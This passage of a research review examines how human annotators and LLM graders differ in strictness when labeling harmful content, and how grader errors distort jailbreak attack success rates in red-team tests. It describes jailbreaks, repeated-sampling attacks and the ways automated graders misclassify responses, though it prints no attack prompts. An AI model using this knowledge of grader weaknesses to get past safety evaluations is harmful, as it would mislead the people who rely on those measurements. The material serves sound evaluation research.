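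All of this works only if misses are discovered equally often for every annotator. Even with pneumonia, a miss is recorded only if the patient returns to a veterans' hospital and the second doctor makes the right diagnosis. With harmful content, how often misses are discovered depends heavily on the kind of harm. Suppose A's 20 misses are crude insults, 80 percent of which users report, and B's 60 are dangerous medical advice that sounds sensible, 10 percent of which users report. The developer receives 16 reports about A's items and 6 about B's, and concludes that A is the weaker annotator.

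User reports work best when the person who sees the content is also the one it harms. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poison recipe and gets it has no reason to report it. If an annotator failed to flag that kind of response, the mistake may be discovered only if it leads to an incident, and serious incidents are too rare to rank annotators by.

Appeals cover the opposite error. An author whose post is removed can object, and a successful objection suggests that the flag was wrong. But many people don't appeal. Only about 65 percent of the claimants Canada refused went to court, even though appealing let most of them stay in the country until the case was decided. A history teacher whose chatbot won't quote a leaflet will probably look up the words elsewhere without telling the developer.

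Expert review can find both kinds of error if the experts see a random sample of passed items as well as flagged ones. Among 100 flagged items, they would find about 18 false alarms for A and 36 for B. Among 100 passed items, they would find about 3 misses for A and 8 for B. If only 1 percent of the content were harmful, even several hundred passed items might contain no misses. An expert's opinion is also less reliable than a laboratory result. The study of the ten clinicians scored them against a radiologist's reading, and Chan and colleagues found that radiologists differ a great deal in skill.

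Asking annotators how hard they found each item is no substitute for measuring their skill. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) found that fingerprint examiners differ in how they report difficulty, and that these differences are not directly related to their skill. Examiners can also call a print useless or a comparison inconclusive, and the study recommends telling them when those answers are mistaken too. If an "unsure" answer is never marked as a mistake, an annotator could choose it for every hard item and have no recorded errors.

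Chan and colleagues give three conditions for using their method elsewhere. Cases must reach people quasi-randomly, some evidence of the truth must surface after at least one of the decisions, and the decision must aim to match a fact. A developer can meet the first two by assigning cases randomly and paying for expert review. The third is harder to meet. Whether a patient has pneumonia is a fact, but whether the answer quoting the leaflet counts as harmful depends on a rule about quotation that the developer hasn't written. No report, appeal or incident will show what that rule should have been.

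## Several people rating the same content

A developer can still find out how many people would call the answer quoting the leaflet harmful. That takes many annotators per item, and most projects use only three to five. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains 60 to 123 labels for each of 1,340 chatbot conversations. The conversations come from a larger set in which people tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each has at most five turns, and annotators judged the chatbot's last reply.

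Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States and had each of them label the same 350 of these conversations. They aimed for equal numbers in twelve groups (three age groups crossed with four racial or ethnic groups). They later dropped 19 people whose work looked careless, for example because they answered suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The other 104 produced 36,400 labels.

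Each person answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy. A single "yes" made the overall label unsafe. Of the labels, 33 percent were unsafe, 6 percent were unsure and the rest were safe. The rule magnifies small differences in strictness. If the answers were unrelated, someone with a 2.5 percent chance of answering "yes" to each question would flag 33 percent of replies, while someone with a 5 percent chance would flag 56 percent.

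In-house safety experts labeled the same 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34 percent of them. The experts were stricter in 30 percent of conversations, choosing "unsafe" when the crowd's majority chose "safe", and more lenient in 4 percent. Hiring more people like the first 104 would not have closed that gap, because a larger crowd gives a more precise estimate of how strict the crowd is without making it stricter.

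### How much depends on the annotator

Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for the 350 conversations. That is low, but alpha doesn't show whether some annotators are stricter in general or different people object to different things.

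*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of the conversation from the effect of the annotator's strictness. Its model, fitted to all 1,340 conversations and 252 annotators, gives each conversation a score for how readily people flag it and each annotator a score for how readily they flag. The standard deviation was 0.89 for conversations and 0.85 for annotators. Whatever the two scores can't predict has a standard deviation of 1 on this scale. Measured by squared standard deviation, about 32 percent of the variation comes from the conversation, 28 percent from the annotator's general strictness, and 40 percent from particular people's reactions to particular conversations, including slips.

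Whether a conversation was flagged depended almost as much on the annotator as on the content. If an average annotator would flag a conversation half the time, one who is a standard deviation stricter would flag it 80 percent of the time, and one who is a standard deviation more lenient would flag it 20 percent of the time.

These shares come from deliberate attempts to provoke a chatbot. In ordinary traffic, most replies are about topics like recipes or homework, and even a strict annotator would pass nearly all of them. The true spread between annotators may also be larger than 0.85. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 people as unreliable, and one of the warning signs they looked for was disagreeing with others unusually often. They checked each suspicious case by hand, but a careful annotator who was unusually strict or lenient could still have looked unreliable.

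### Harmfulness plus severity

Researchers who study exams and other tests have a standard way of separating the item from the person who scores it, the many-facet Rasch model. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a flag equal the item's harmfulness plus the annotator's severity:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=h_i+s_j.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ flags item $i$. If a borderline item has a harmfulness of 0 and an annotator has a severity of +1, the log-odds of a flag are 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and the probability is 73 percent.

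| | Annotator at −1 | Annotator at 0 | Annotator at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline item (0) | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Clearly harmful item (3) | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The most lenient and the strictest of these annotators are 46 points apart on the borderline item but only 10 points apart on the clear one. A developer who tests new annotators on obvious cases will therefore learn little about how strict they are.

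The model also makes it possible to measure severity without knowing how harmful any item is. Suppose A and B label the same item. The odds that A alone flags it, rather than B alone, are

$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}=\frac{e^{h+s_A}}{e^{h+s_B}}=e^{s_A-s_B}.$$

When two annotators disagree about an item, the odds that the stricter one flagged it depend on the gap in their severity and not on how harmful the item is, so the gap can be estimated from their disagreements. For annotators with severities of +1 and −1, those odds are about 7.4 to 1. The milder annotator is then the one who flags in 12 percent of their disagreements, which is within the range of 10 to 20 percent that Sigstad found among appeal judges. Some reversals are therefore expected even if everyone ranks the items in the same order but applies the ranking a little unevenly.

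The same formula shows when one severity score per person isn't enough. In the earlier example, A was stricter on violence and B on sex. The posts that only A flagged outnumbered those that only B flagged by 3 to 2, so A's severity score is 0.4 higher than B's. If one score each were enough, that ratio would be the same for violent and sexual posts, apart from chance variation, but all the sexual posts that only one of them flagged were flagged by B.

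Annotators don't all have to see the same items, as long as some shared items link them. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus consists of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people labeled, using ten questions that range from general sentiment to dehumanization and calls for genocide. Seventy of the comments have more than 200 annotations each and formed the basis of the common scale. Having Ada and Ben both rate a shared set like this could also settle whether Ada, in the self-harm queue, is really stricter than Ben, in the cooking queue.

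Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, plot the severities of the human annotators as a curve on that scale and find that all nine language models they tested are stricter than the median person. (They give severity the opposite sign, so their "severe" annotators flag less.) In Homan and colleagues' model of the DICES ratings, the spread among human annotators has a standard deviation of 0.85, which is roughly 1.4 in the units of the table above, so differences between real annotators can easily be larger than those in the example.

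An annotator can also have average severity overall but be inconsistent from item to item. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) adds a second number for each annotator, which measures how much their severity varies. Suppose an annotator with an average severity of 0 is equally likely to be 2 units too strict or too lenient on any item. They flag a clearly harmful item (3) 86 percent of the time, while a consistent annotator with the same average flags it 95 percent of the time. They flag a clearly safe item (−3) 14 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The inconsistent annotator therefore misses more harmful items and raises more false alarms, like the less skilled radiologists.

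### What background explains

Demographic groups explain little of the difference in strictness between individuals, so developers probably can't correct for it by recruiting a balanced team. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) fitted models to several safety datasets. Demographic information improved the models' fit in all but two datasets, but it reduced the unexplained variation between annotators by only 5.25 percent on average.

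The DICES results are similar. Homan and colleagues added race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection to their model, and let race interact with the others. The standard deviation between annotators fell from 0.85 to 0.81, a change well within the margin of error. The share of all variation that the model explained rose from 58.8 to 60.4 percent.

Homan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that demographics play "a powerful role". They point to combinations of traits. South Asian women, for instance, flagged more often than White annotators, and East Asian women flagged less often. Both conclusions can be right. Suppose annotators vary as much as those in DICES, and a difference between two equally large groups accounts for 5 percent of that variation. On a borderline item, a typical member of one group would flag 42 percent of the time and a typical member of the other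 58 percent. A platform that hired from only one of the groups would notice the difference, even though you can't predict much about how strict someone is from their group.

Political groups don't agree much among themselves either. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) studied ratings of 2,338 comments on the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. On a scale like Krippendorff's alpha, agreement was 0.14 among Republicans and 0.15 between Republicans and everyone else. It was 0.18 among Democrats and 0.15 between Democrats and everyone else.

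More specific attitudes predict ratings better, but partly because asking about them comes close to asking for the rating itself. *Who and What?* (2026) found two annotator characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of its data: whether annotators were fine with seeing that particular post, and whether they thought it should be removed.

### Policies inferred from labels

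Oesterling and colleagues infer each annotator's implied safety policy from the labels alone. Asking annotators for their reasons takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they decided. The researchers use a language model to list concepts that matter for safety, such as ammunition, and a program marks which concepts each text contains. For each annotator, they then fit a simple rule that predicts the labels from the concepts. In one version, the rule is a list of concept combinations, and it flags a text that contains any of them and counts every other text as safe.

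As a check, the researchers told one copy of a language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred rules recovered this difference, relying on drugs for the first copy and on weapons for the second.

Oesterling and colleagues report that the method is more than 80 percent accurate when language models act as annotators, but that figure describes the better results. Across five models and two datasets, accuracy ranged from 71 to 83 percent. Accuracy can also hide missed flags, because a rule that predicts "safe" too often can still be right most of the time. For two of the annotators, the rules reproduced fewer than half of the flags on one dataset. The inferred policies are therefore best read as partial descriptions.

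In the 350 DICES conversations, the method found three annotator habits that did not appear in the experts' labels. Some annotators flagged conversations in which the user was offensive but the chatbot replied harmlessly. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user had said. The third habit was flagging follow-up questions that invited the user to say more about a harmful topic.

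Oesterling and colleagues sort disagreement into mistakes, unclear policy and differing values. They class the first habit as a mistake, because the task was to judge the reply, and the other two as signs of unclear policy. The remedy for mistakes is better training, the remedy for unclear policy is a clearer rule, and the remedy for differing values is deliberation about whose view should count. But unclear instructions may also have caused the first habit. The screen highlighted the last reply, while Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as checking whether "the conversation contains any harmful content".

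Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between unclear policy and differing values is also blurred. Deciding whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a racist remark is a value judgment, even when the decision is written into the policy.

The analysis has two other weaknesses. It covers all 123 annotators, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped for careless work, so some inferred policies may describe people who barely read the content. It also looks for rules that individuals follow and the experts don't, which can only explain why someone flagged content that the experts passed. When the two disagreed in DICES, the experts had usually flagged content that most annotators passed.

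Oesterling and colleagues also compared demographic groups. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot answered kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most millennials labeled this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. For most demographic groups, the method found conversations that the group's majority had labeled unsafe but the overall majority had labeled safe, so a filter trained on the overall majority's labels would not learn those objections.

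They propose adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules. Because every rule in the system is a reason to flag content, this can only make the filter stricter. It works if the majority is too lenient about content that harms a minority, but not if the majority is too strict.

### Targeted groups and outsiders

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) reports that majorities are often too strict in this sense. Its dataset has 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, and 4,302 further items that place a post in an invented conversation. Six of the 828 annotators labeled each item, three from the group in question and three outsiders. The two sides disagreed on 27.5 percent of the items, and the outsiders flagged harm more often overall. Posts about Asian people were an exception, where outsiders more often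 missed harm that Asian annotators saw.

With three people on each side, some of this difference is chance. If 40 percent of a population would call a post toxic, two trios drawn from that population would reach opposite majorities on it 46 percent of the time. Most posts are less divisive, but at the levels of agreement that Suvarna and colleagues report (alphas from 0.30 to 0.47), a rough calculation suggests that two trios from the same population would still differ on about a fifth to a quarter of items. The direction of the difference is better evidence than its size, because chance alone would not make outsiders systematically stricter about posts on women and more lenient about posts on Asians.

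It is also unclear whether this is a difference in values. Annotators had to say whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. That is closer to a question of fact, and members of the group are better placed to answer it. On this reading, outsiders who flag a harmless remark about women are guessing wrongly what women would mind, which shows a lack of skill rather than a different moral view. Suvarna and colleagues accordingly treat the group's own ratings as correct, though members of a group also disagree with each other.

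### Error or legitimate disagreement

Given findings like these, some researchers treat an annotator's leniency as measurement error and want to remove it, while others regard it as legitimate disagreement that averaging hides.

Those who see differences in leniency as error argue that the developer has a policy and pays annotators to apply it. If a chatbot refuses to answer the history teacher because a strict annotator happened to get the training example, the refusal is bad luck for the teacher and doesn't respect anyone's values. On this view, a strict annotator is like a kitchen scale that reads ten grams too heavy. The Rasch model estimates the offset and subtracts it, leaving a measurement of the item.

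Careful training seems to produce consistent labels. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, used ten trained annotators, who reached a kappa of 0.93. (Kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.) *Hatemoji* (2021), which covers hate expressed with emoji, gave three annotators detailed guidelines. They disagreed about 289 of 3,930 cases or found them unrealistic, and the researchers then interviewed each annotator separately. The researchers judged 119 of the 289 cases ambiguous or unrealistic, which suggests that most of the other 170 were annotators' mistakes. After the researchers replaced the 119 cases, kappa was 0.85.

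But these cases were meant to be clear-cut, and the projects replaced or dropped those that weren't. The Rasch model predicts that even annotators of very different severity will mostly agree on clear cases, so the figures don't show that training made annotators' severity more similar. A definition alone may do little to improve agreement on harder material. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) showed Twitter's definition of hateful conduct to some participants and not to others before they rated tweets about refugees. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

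The opposing view is that there is no known correct level of harm to check annotators against. Subtracting each annotator's severity moves them all to the group average, which depends on whom the developer hired. Homan and colleagues give an example from DICES in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe, including 70 percent of the Black annotators and 36 percent of the White ones. If 60 percent of the annotators had been White and each group had flagged it at the same rate as before, the share calling it unsafe would have fallen to 48 percent, no longer a majority.

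Chance alone would produce a gap this large between two groups of about 25 people in roughly one conversation in fifty, so a search through 350 conversations would turn up a few meaningless gaps. But the history of lynching is an obvious explanation for this one, and a single severity score per annotator would not capture the difference. Sachdeva and Boudol mention earlier work on the hate speech corpus that found, more generally, that people label comments differently when the target is a group they belong to.

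Low agreement alone doesn't show whether raters have different values or the content is hard to judge. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, 0.71 for recognizing adult content and 0.25 for recognizing scams. Whether a tweet is a scam is a question of fact, but it is hard to answer from the tweet alone. That difficulty is a more plausible explanation for the low kappa than people's values differing more about scams than about hate.

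*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a better criterion. Disagreement is reducible if it shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it doesn't. By this criterion, ModelCitizens is at least weak evidence that the disagreement is irreducible. Adding a conversation around the posts reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders for posts about Asian and Black people, but increased it for the other six groups. The experiment was imperfect because a language model invented the conversations and half of them were meant to make the post look worse.

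Annotators' comments can show which kind of disagreement is involved. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) collected 5,372 comments from 637 people who rated AI-generated images. One image came with the description "Red paint over man sleeping". Most people called the image violent, and several explained that the paint looked like blood. A rule on whether to judge the picture or its description might settle that dispute. In other comments, people raised moral objections that the form's categories didn't cover. People also rated images as more harmful to others than to themselves, so the same person can look strict or lenient depending on which harm the developer asks about.

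Some methods for cleaning data assume that the error view is right. Pandita and colleagues score annotators with CrowdTruth, which rates them by how much they agree with others, adjusting for how ambiguous the items are. It will give a low score to someone who clicks at random, but it may also give one to a team's only Burmese reader for recognizing a slur that the others miss.

The bail model suggests separating an annotator's general severity, which applies equally to every item, from a tendency to object to particular things. General severity may reflect how much worse the annotator considers a miss than a false alarm. For a safety filter, that is the developer's decision, since the developer knows what other safeguards stand between the chatbot and a harmful outcome and is responsible for the result. Subtracting general severity therefore loses little of what annotators were hired to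 provide. Subtracting objections to particular things could lose more, because they may contain knowledge or a moral view that the developer lacks. In DICES, general severity accounts for 28 percent of the variation and reactions to particular conversations for 40 percent, so correcting for severity alone would leave the larger part of the disagreement.

### The same person on another day

That 40 percent is hard to interpret because it includes both firm differences of opinion and slips. For example, the annotators at −1 and +1 disagree on the borderline item 61 percent of the time. If each decision depends partly on mood or attention, the annotator at −1 would also contradict their own earlier label 39 percent of the time when labeling that item again. But the model would fit a single round of labels equally well if this annotator had a firm view of every item and never changed a label.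 Telling these two cases apart requires a second round of labels from the same people.

Few projects have checked whether annotators rate the same content consistently when they see it again. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reported no known earlier hate speech project that had done so. Zhang and colleagues expect the same person to rate the same comment differently after enough time, because beliefs change, but the study they cite tracked how hateful comments changed over time and did not ask the same people twice. Asylum judges became stricter over a few years, but they were deciding new cases.

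*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that annotators were fairly consistent with themselves on a different task, rating the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Different annotators agreed much less, with alphas of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. This suggests that differences between people can be lasting and not just noise. But the result may not apply to ratings of harm, where a one-point change is enough to turn "safe" into "harmful" if the rating is close to the cutoff.

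DICES may already contain some of the missing evidence. Its first two rounds covered the same 990 conversations, and 13 people took part in both, so some of them may have labeled the same conversation twice. If they changed their labels nearly as often as two equally strict raters disagree with each other, most of the 40 percent is noise, and averaging over more people would remove it. If they rarely changed their labels, most of it comes from raters consistently holding different views, and averaging would hide that disagreement.

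## Automated graders in red-team tests

Few projects have asked people to label the same content twice, but automated graders can label it repeatedly at low cost. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) paid $290.50 to have language models produce 267,246 labels for online shop products, about a tenth of a cent per label. At that price, every grader can label every response, so a developer can compare graders' strictness directly, without randomly assigning responses to graders.

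Some LLM graders almost always give the same response the same label. The grader in *The Safety Operator* (2026) labeled each response five times, and all five labels matched in 99.79 percent of cases. This figure excludes the 2.7 percent of responses that never got a usable label. The researchers had set the grader's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. A grader this consistent makes few of the slips a tired annotator makes, but it can still repeat the same error in all five labels.

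### From a response to a success rate

xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) describes a typical procedure. xAI wrote thousands of requests for help with serious crimes and sent them to its chatbot, both as they were and with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safeguards. Another model then decided whether each response was a proper refusal, and xAI reported the share of requests that the chatbot had answered. For the requests with a jailbreak, that share is an attack success rate.

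The attack success rate depends on the grading rule. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and any rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. A response rated 3 gives some relevant information but has caveats or gaps. A cutoff of 4 would produce lower success rates for the same responses. The raters also counted instructions that wouldn't work as harmful if the model was trying to comply, so a grader that looks for usable instructions would disagree with them without necessarily being wrong.

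The choice of requests matters too. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about politics. Without any jailbreak, the models in that comparison were counted as failing on 31 to 52 percent of the 160 requests, which probably reflects the requests as much as the models.

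Testers also have to decide how many tries each request gets. If a model has a probability $p$ of giving a harmful response on each try, the probability of at least one in $K$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If $p$, the chance that a single try counts as a success, is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier paper had compared an attack that could pick from 392 responses per request, with a success rate of 89 percent, to an attack that got one response per request, with a success rate of 31 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 requests to an old model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each without any jailbreak, at a setting that makes its output vary a lot. For 83 percent of the requests, the model gave at least one response that counted as a success.

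A grader's false alarms add up over repeated tries. Suppose a model never says anything harmful, but the grader wrongly flags 1 percent of its responses, independently each time. With 392 tries per request, the model's measured attack success rate would be 98 percent.

### When the grader changes the ranking

Even with one try per request, the measured attack success rate can be far from the true one. It is the share of responses the grader flags, so it depends on the grader's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) as well as on how many responses are actually harmful.

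Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both produce harmful responses half the time, and a grader that correctly classifies 80 percent of the responses from each. The second model still looks much less safe, with a measured rate of 60 percent compared with 46 percent for the first, because the grader makes a different mix of errors on each. Out of 100 responses from each model, it might catch 38 of the first model's 50 harmful ones and wrongly flag 8 harmless ones, but catch 45 of the second model's 50 and wrongly flag 15.

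Let $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ be the true shares of harmful responses from models A and B. If a grader has the same error rates on both models, the expected gap between their measured rates is

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B).$$

The errors then make the gap look smaller than it is. But they can't reverse the order of the two models, provided the grader flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones.

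Reversals do occur in published results. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one from a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who graded attacks on two Claude models both with a rule-based program and with a language model:

| Grader | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 24% | 40% |
| Language model | 64% | 36% |

The rule-based program rated Haiku as the safer model, while the language model rated Sonnet as safer. Both Claude models are long out of date, so the figures don't describe current ones, but the measurement problem is the same for any model. Unless one of the gaps was due to chance, either the two graders used different criteria for success, or at least one of them made different errors on Haiku than on Sonnet.

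The table also shows that neither grader was consistently stricter. The language model graded 40 percentage points more of Haiku's responses as successes than the rule-based program did, and 4 points fewer of Sonnet's. If both graded the same responses, they disagreed on at least 40 percent of Haiku's, because a 40-point gap requires at least that many differing grades.

There is some direct evidence that graders' error rates differ between models. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their graders often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Another study found that attack success rates fell when models wrote longer responses. Extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the grader's errors depended on length. They recommend reporting a grader's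 error rates separately for each model and each attack, which few jailbreak studies do.

### Checking graders against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the most pessimistic check of graders against human labels. It used 100 harmful requests, five attack methods and four open models ranging in size from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B. The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and paid annotators to label another 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments, they agreed with 95 percent of the labels.

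Developers usually test graders on ordinary harmful and harmless text. The researchers examined three ways in which red-team responses differ from such text: an attack can distort the response, each model has its own style, and some kinds of harm, such as propaganda, are harder to recognize than others, such as explicit violence. To compare attacks and models, they used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

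The four graders did little better than that. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, correctly classified about 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to requests without a jailbreak, and about 58 percent of the larger Gemma model's. Another grader, JailJudge, scored a harmful response from Llama above a harmless one between 48 and 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50 percent. Because the graders were poor at telling harmful responses from harmless ones in these tests, making them stricter or more lenient would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other.

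However, the study doesn't show that graders are close to guessing on red-team responses in general. People labeled only responses that another automated grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged, because labeling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. The sample therefore leaves out the easy cases and any harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 800 are refusals that any grader recognizes and 200 are hard cases, half of them harmful. A grader catches 80 of the 100 harmful responses and wrongly flags 70 of the 100 harmless hard cases. It correctly classifies 55 percent of the hard cases and 91 percent of all responses. It reports 150 successful attacks when there were 100, but someone who saw only the 91 percent figure would trust it.

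The study corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of the grader's flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after the correction. The method ignores harmful responses that the grader missed, so it can only lower a rate. It also depends on the share of correct flags, which the paper reports inconsistently. The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives their shares as 78 and 22 percent, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts fit better with the paper's remark that high ratings were rarer than low ones. If the counts are right, people confirmed only about 22 percent of StrongREJECT's flags.

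The HarmBench classifier did much better in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defenses that included a small comparison of four graders with human labels. It agreed with people on 82 percent of responses in one set and 90 percent in another. The other three graders agreed with people on 69 to 81 percent of responses in the first set. The choice of responses probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, so a grader's accuracy figure means little without a description of the responses it graded.

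Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a report from the industry consortium MLCommons. A group of LLM graders scored whether each response legitimized the harm or helped bring it about. Compared with human labels, the graders missed 16.4 percent of the hazardous responses and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones.

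Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. If the graders flagged 37.9 percent of all safe responses, even a perfectly safe model would have an unsafe-response rate of about 38 percent, but the average rates in the report are 11.1 percent without jailbreaks and 18.7 percent with them. Either the responses that people labeled were harder than the rest, or the published rates already include some correction. Either way, readers can't use the two error rates to calculate the true unsafe-response rates.

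Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses with jailbreaks than without. Maple and colleagues list possible reasons, including the graders' behavior, real robustness, and models refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. By the formula for the gap, the graders could have caused this result only if their error rates differed between responses with and without jailbreaks.

MLCommons found its graders too strict, but the safety organization FAR.AI found its own grader too lenient. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports 84 disagreements between the automated grader and human labels. In 74 of them, the grader had passed a response that people called harmful, and in the other 10 it had flagged one that they called safe. Reviewers then re-examined the disputed responses without seeing the earlier verdicts.

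The graders in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also seem too lenient. One annotator labeled 618 responses without seeing the automated verdicts and counted 494 successful attacks, while the graders counted 402. The researchers had chosen mostly hard cases, including 341 on which the main grader gave inconsistent verdicts across five attempts. The annotator and the grader agreed on those no more often than chance. Even on 80 responses where the grader had given the same verdict all five times, they agreed only 79 percent of the time. Using the annotator's labels where they existed raised the attack success rate by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard.

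Because there was only one annotator, the gap may come from how strict that person was. Strictness varied widely among the DICES annotators, and a second annotator might have agreed with the graders.

### How strict the graders are

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, shows that language models can err in opposite directions on the same posts. The audit covers three small open models with about 7 billion parameters each, which labeled tweets that already had human labels. On offensive language, Zephyr missed 73 percent of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the rest, so it was extremely lenient. The results for hate speech, which made up 43 percent of the tweets in that test, were quite different:

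| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets flagged | All tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr flagged exactly the right share of tweets as hateful, but it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 others. Because these errors cancelled out, its flag rate alone would not reveal them. Zephyr was lenient on offensive language but not on hate speech, so a strictness score from one labeling task may not predict strictness on another. Kotte tried four versions of the instructions, and Mistral flagged at least 65 percent of the tweets under every version.

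These models are small and old. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine much larger models on hate speech, and all were stricter than the median person. They also measured the strictness of 33 models on the comments that anchor their Rasch scale. More capable models were less ready to flag comments (the correlation was 0.52), but capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and models from the same company could differ widely.

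The models' strictness also varied across the ten questions about each comment. They were stricter on the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech than their other answers would suggest, and mostly more lenient on whether it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol's reading of individual cases suggests that models take the questions about extreme content literally but apply the general label broadly. If the same is true of red-team grading, models will count more attacks as successful when judging whether a response is "harmful" than when judging whether it gives specific kinds of help.

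Reversing the order of the questions, so that the one about genocide came first, made the four least capable of the nine models clearly more lenient. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by almost half. Leniency also varied with the target of the comment. All nine models were stricter on comments about Muslims than their general strictness would predict, and most were more lenient on comments about gay people. As with human annotators, a single strictness score leaves out much of how each grader behaves.

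The most thorough measurement of grader strictness comes from school essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting any data. Twelve language models each marked 977 Portuguese essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model gave marks 30 points above the human ones on average, and the strictest gave marks 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. The variation in marks breaks down as follows:

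| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The essay and its topic | 60.2% |
| The grader's general strictness | 16.7% |
| Particular graders' reactions to particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| The same grader marking the same essay again | 7.8% |

The last two rows separate consistent differences in how a grader rates an item from changes when it rates the same item again, which the DICES ratings couldn't do. For these graders, the consistent differences account for about twice as much of the variation as the changes between repeats. The amount of change between repeats depends on the settings, because much of it came from randomness that Sunkavalli had left switched on.

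The usual agreement statistics don't reveal differences in strictness. All twelve models' marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest model would fail many students whom the most lenient would pass. On a set of English essays, the models' average marks were spread over 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by at most 1 percent.

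Scoring essay quality on a thousand-point scale leaves plenty of room for differences in strictness, whereas in safety labeling all graders may agree that a flat refusal is safe. The 219 points therefore can't be converted into points of attack success rate. Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for strictness changed how the graders ranked on agreement with people, and found no change larger than chance could produce.

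In the essay study, all five changes of model version shifted the marks by more than chance would explain. The average mark for the same essays fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. If a red team replaces its grader with a newer version between two tests, part of any change in the attack success rate may come from the grader, even if the instructions are identical.

### Many graders, few independent opinions

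Developers often let several graders vote, hoping that their errors will cancel out. This works well only if they make different errors. Suppose there are $k$ graders whose errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other. The variance of their average error is

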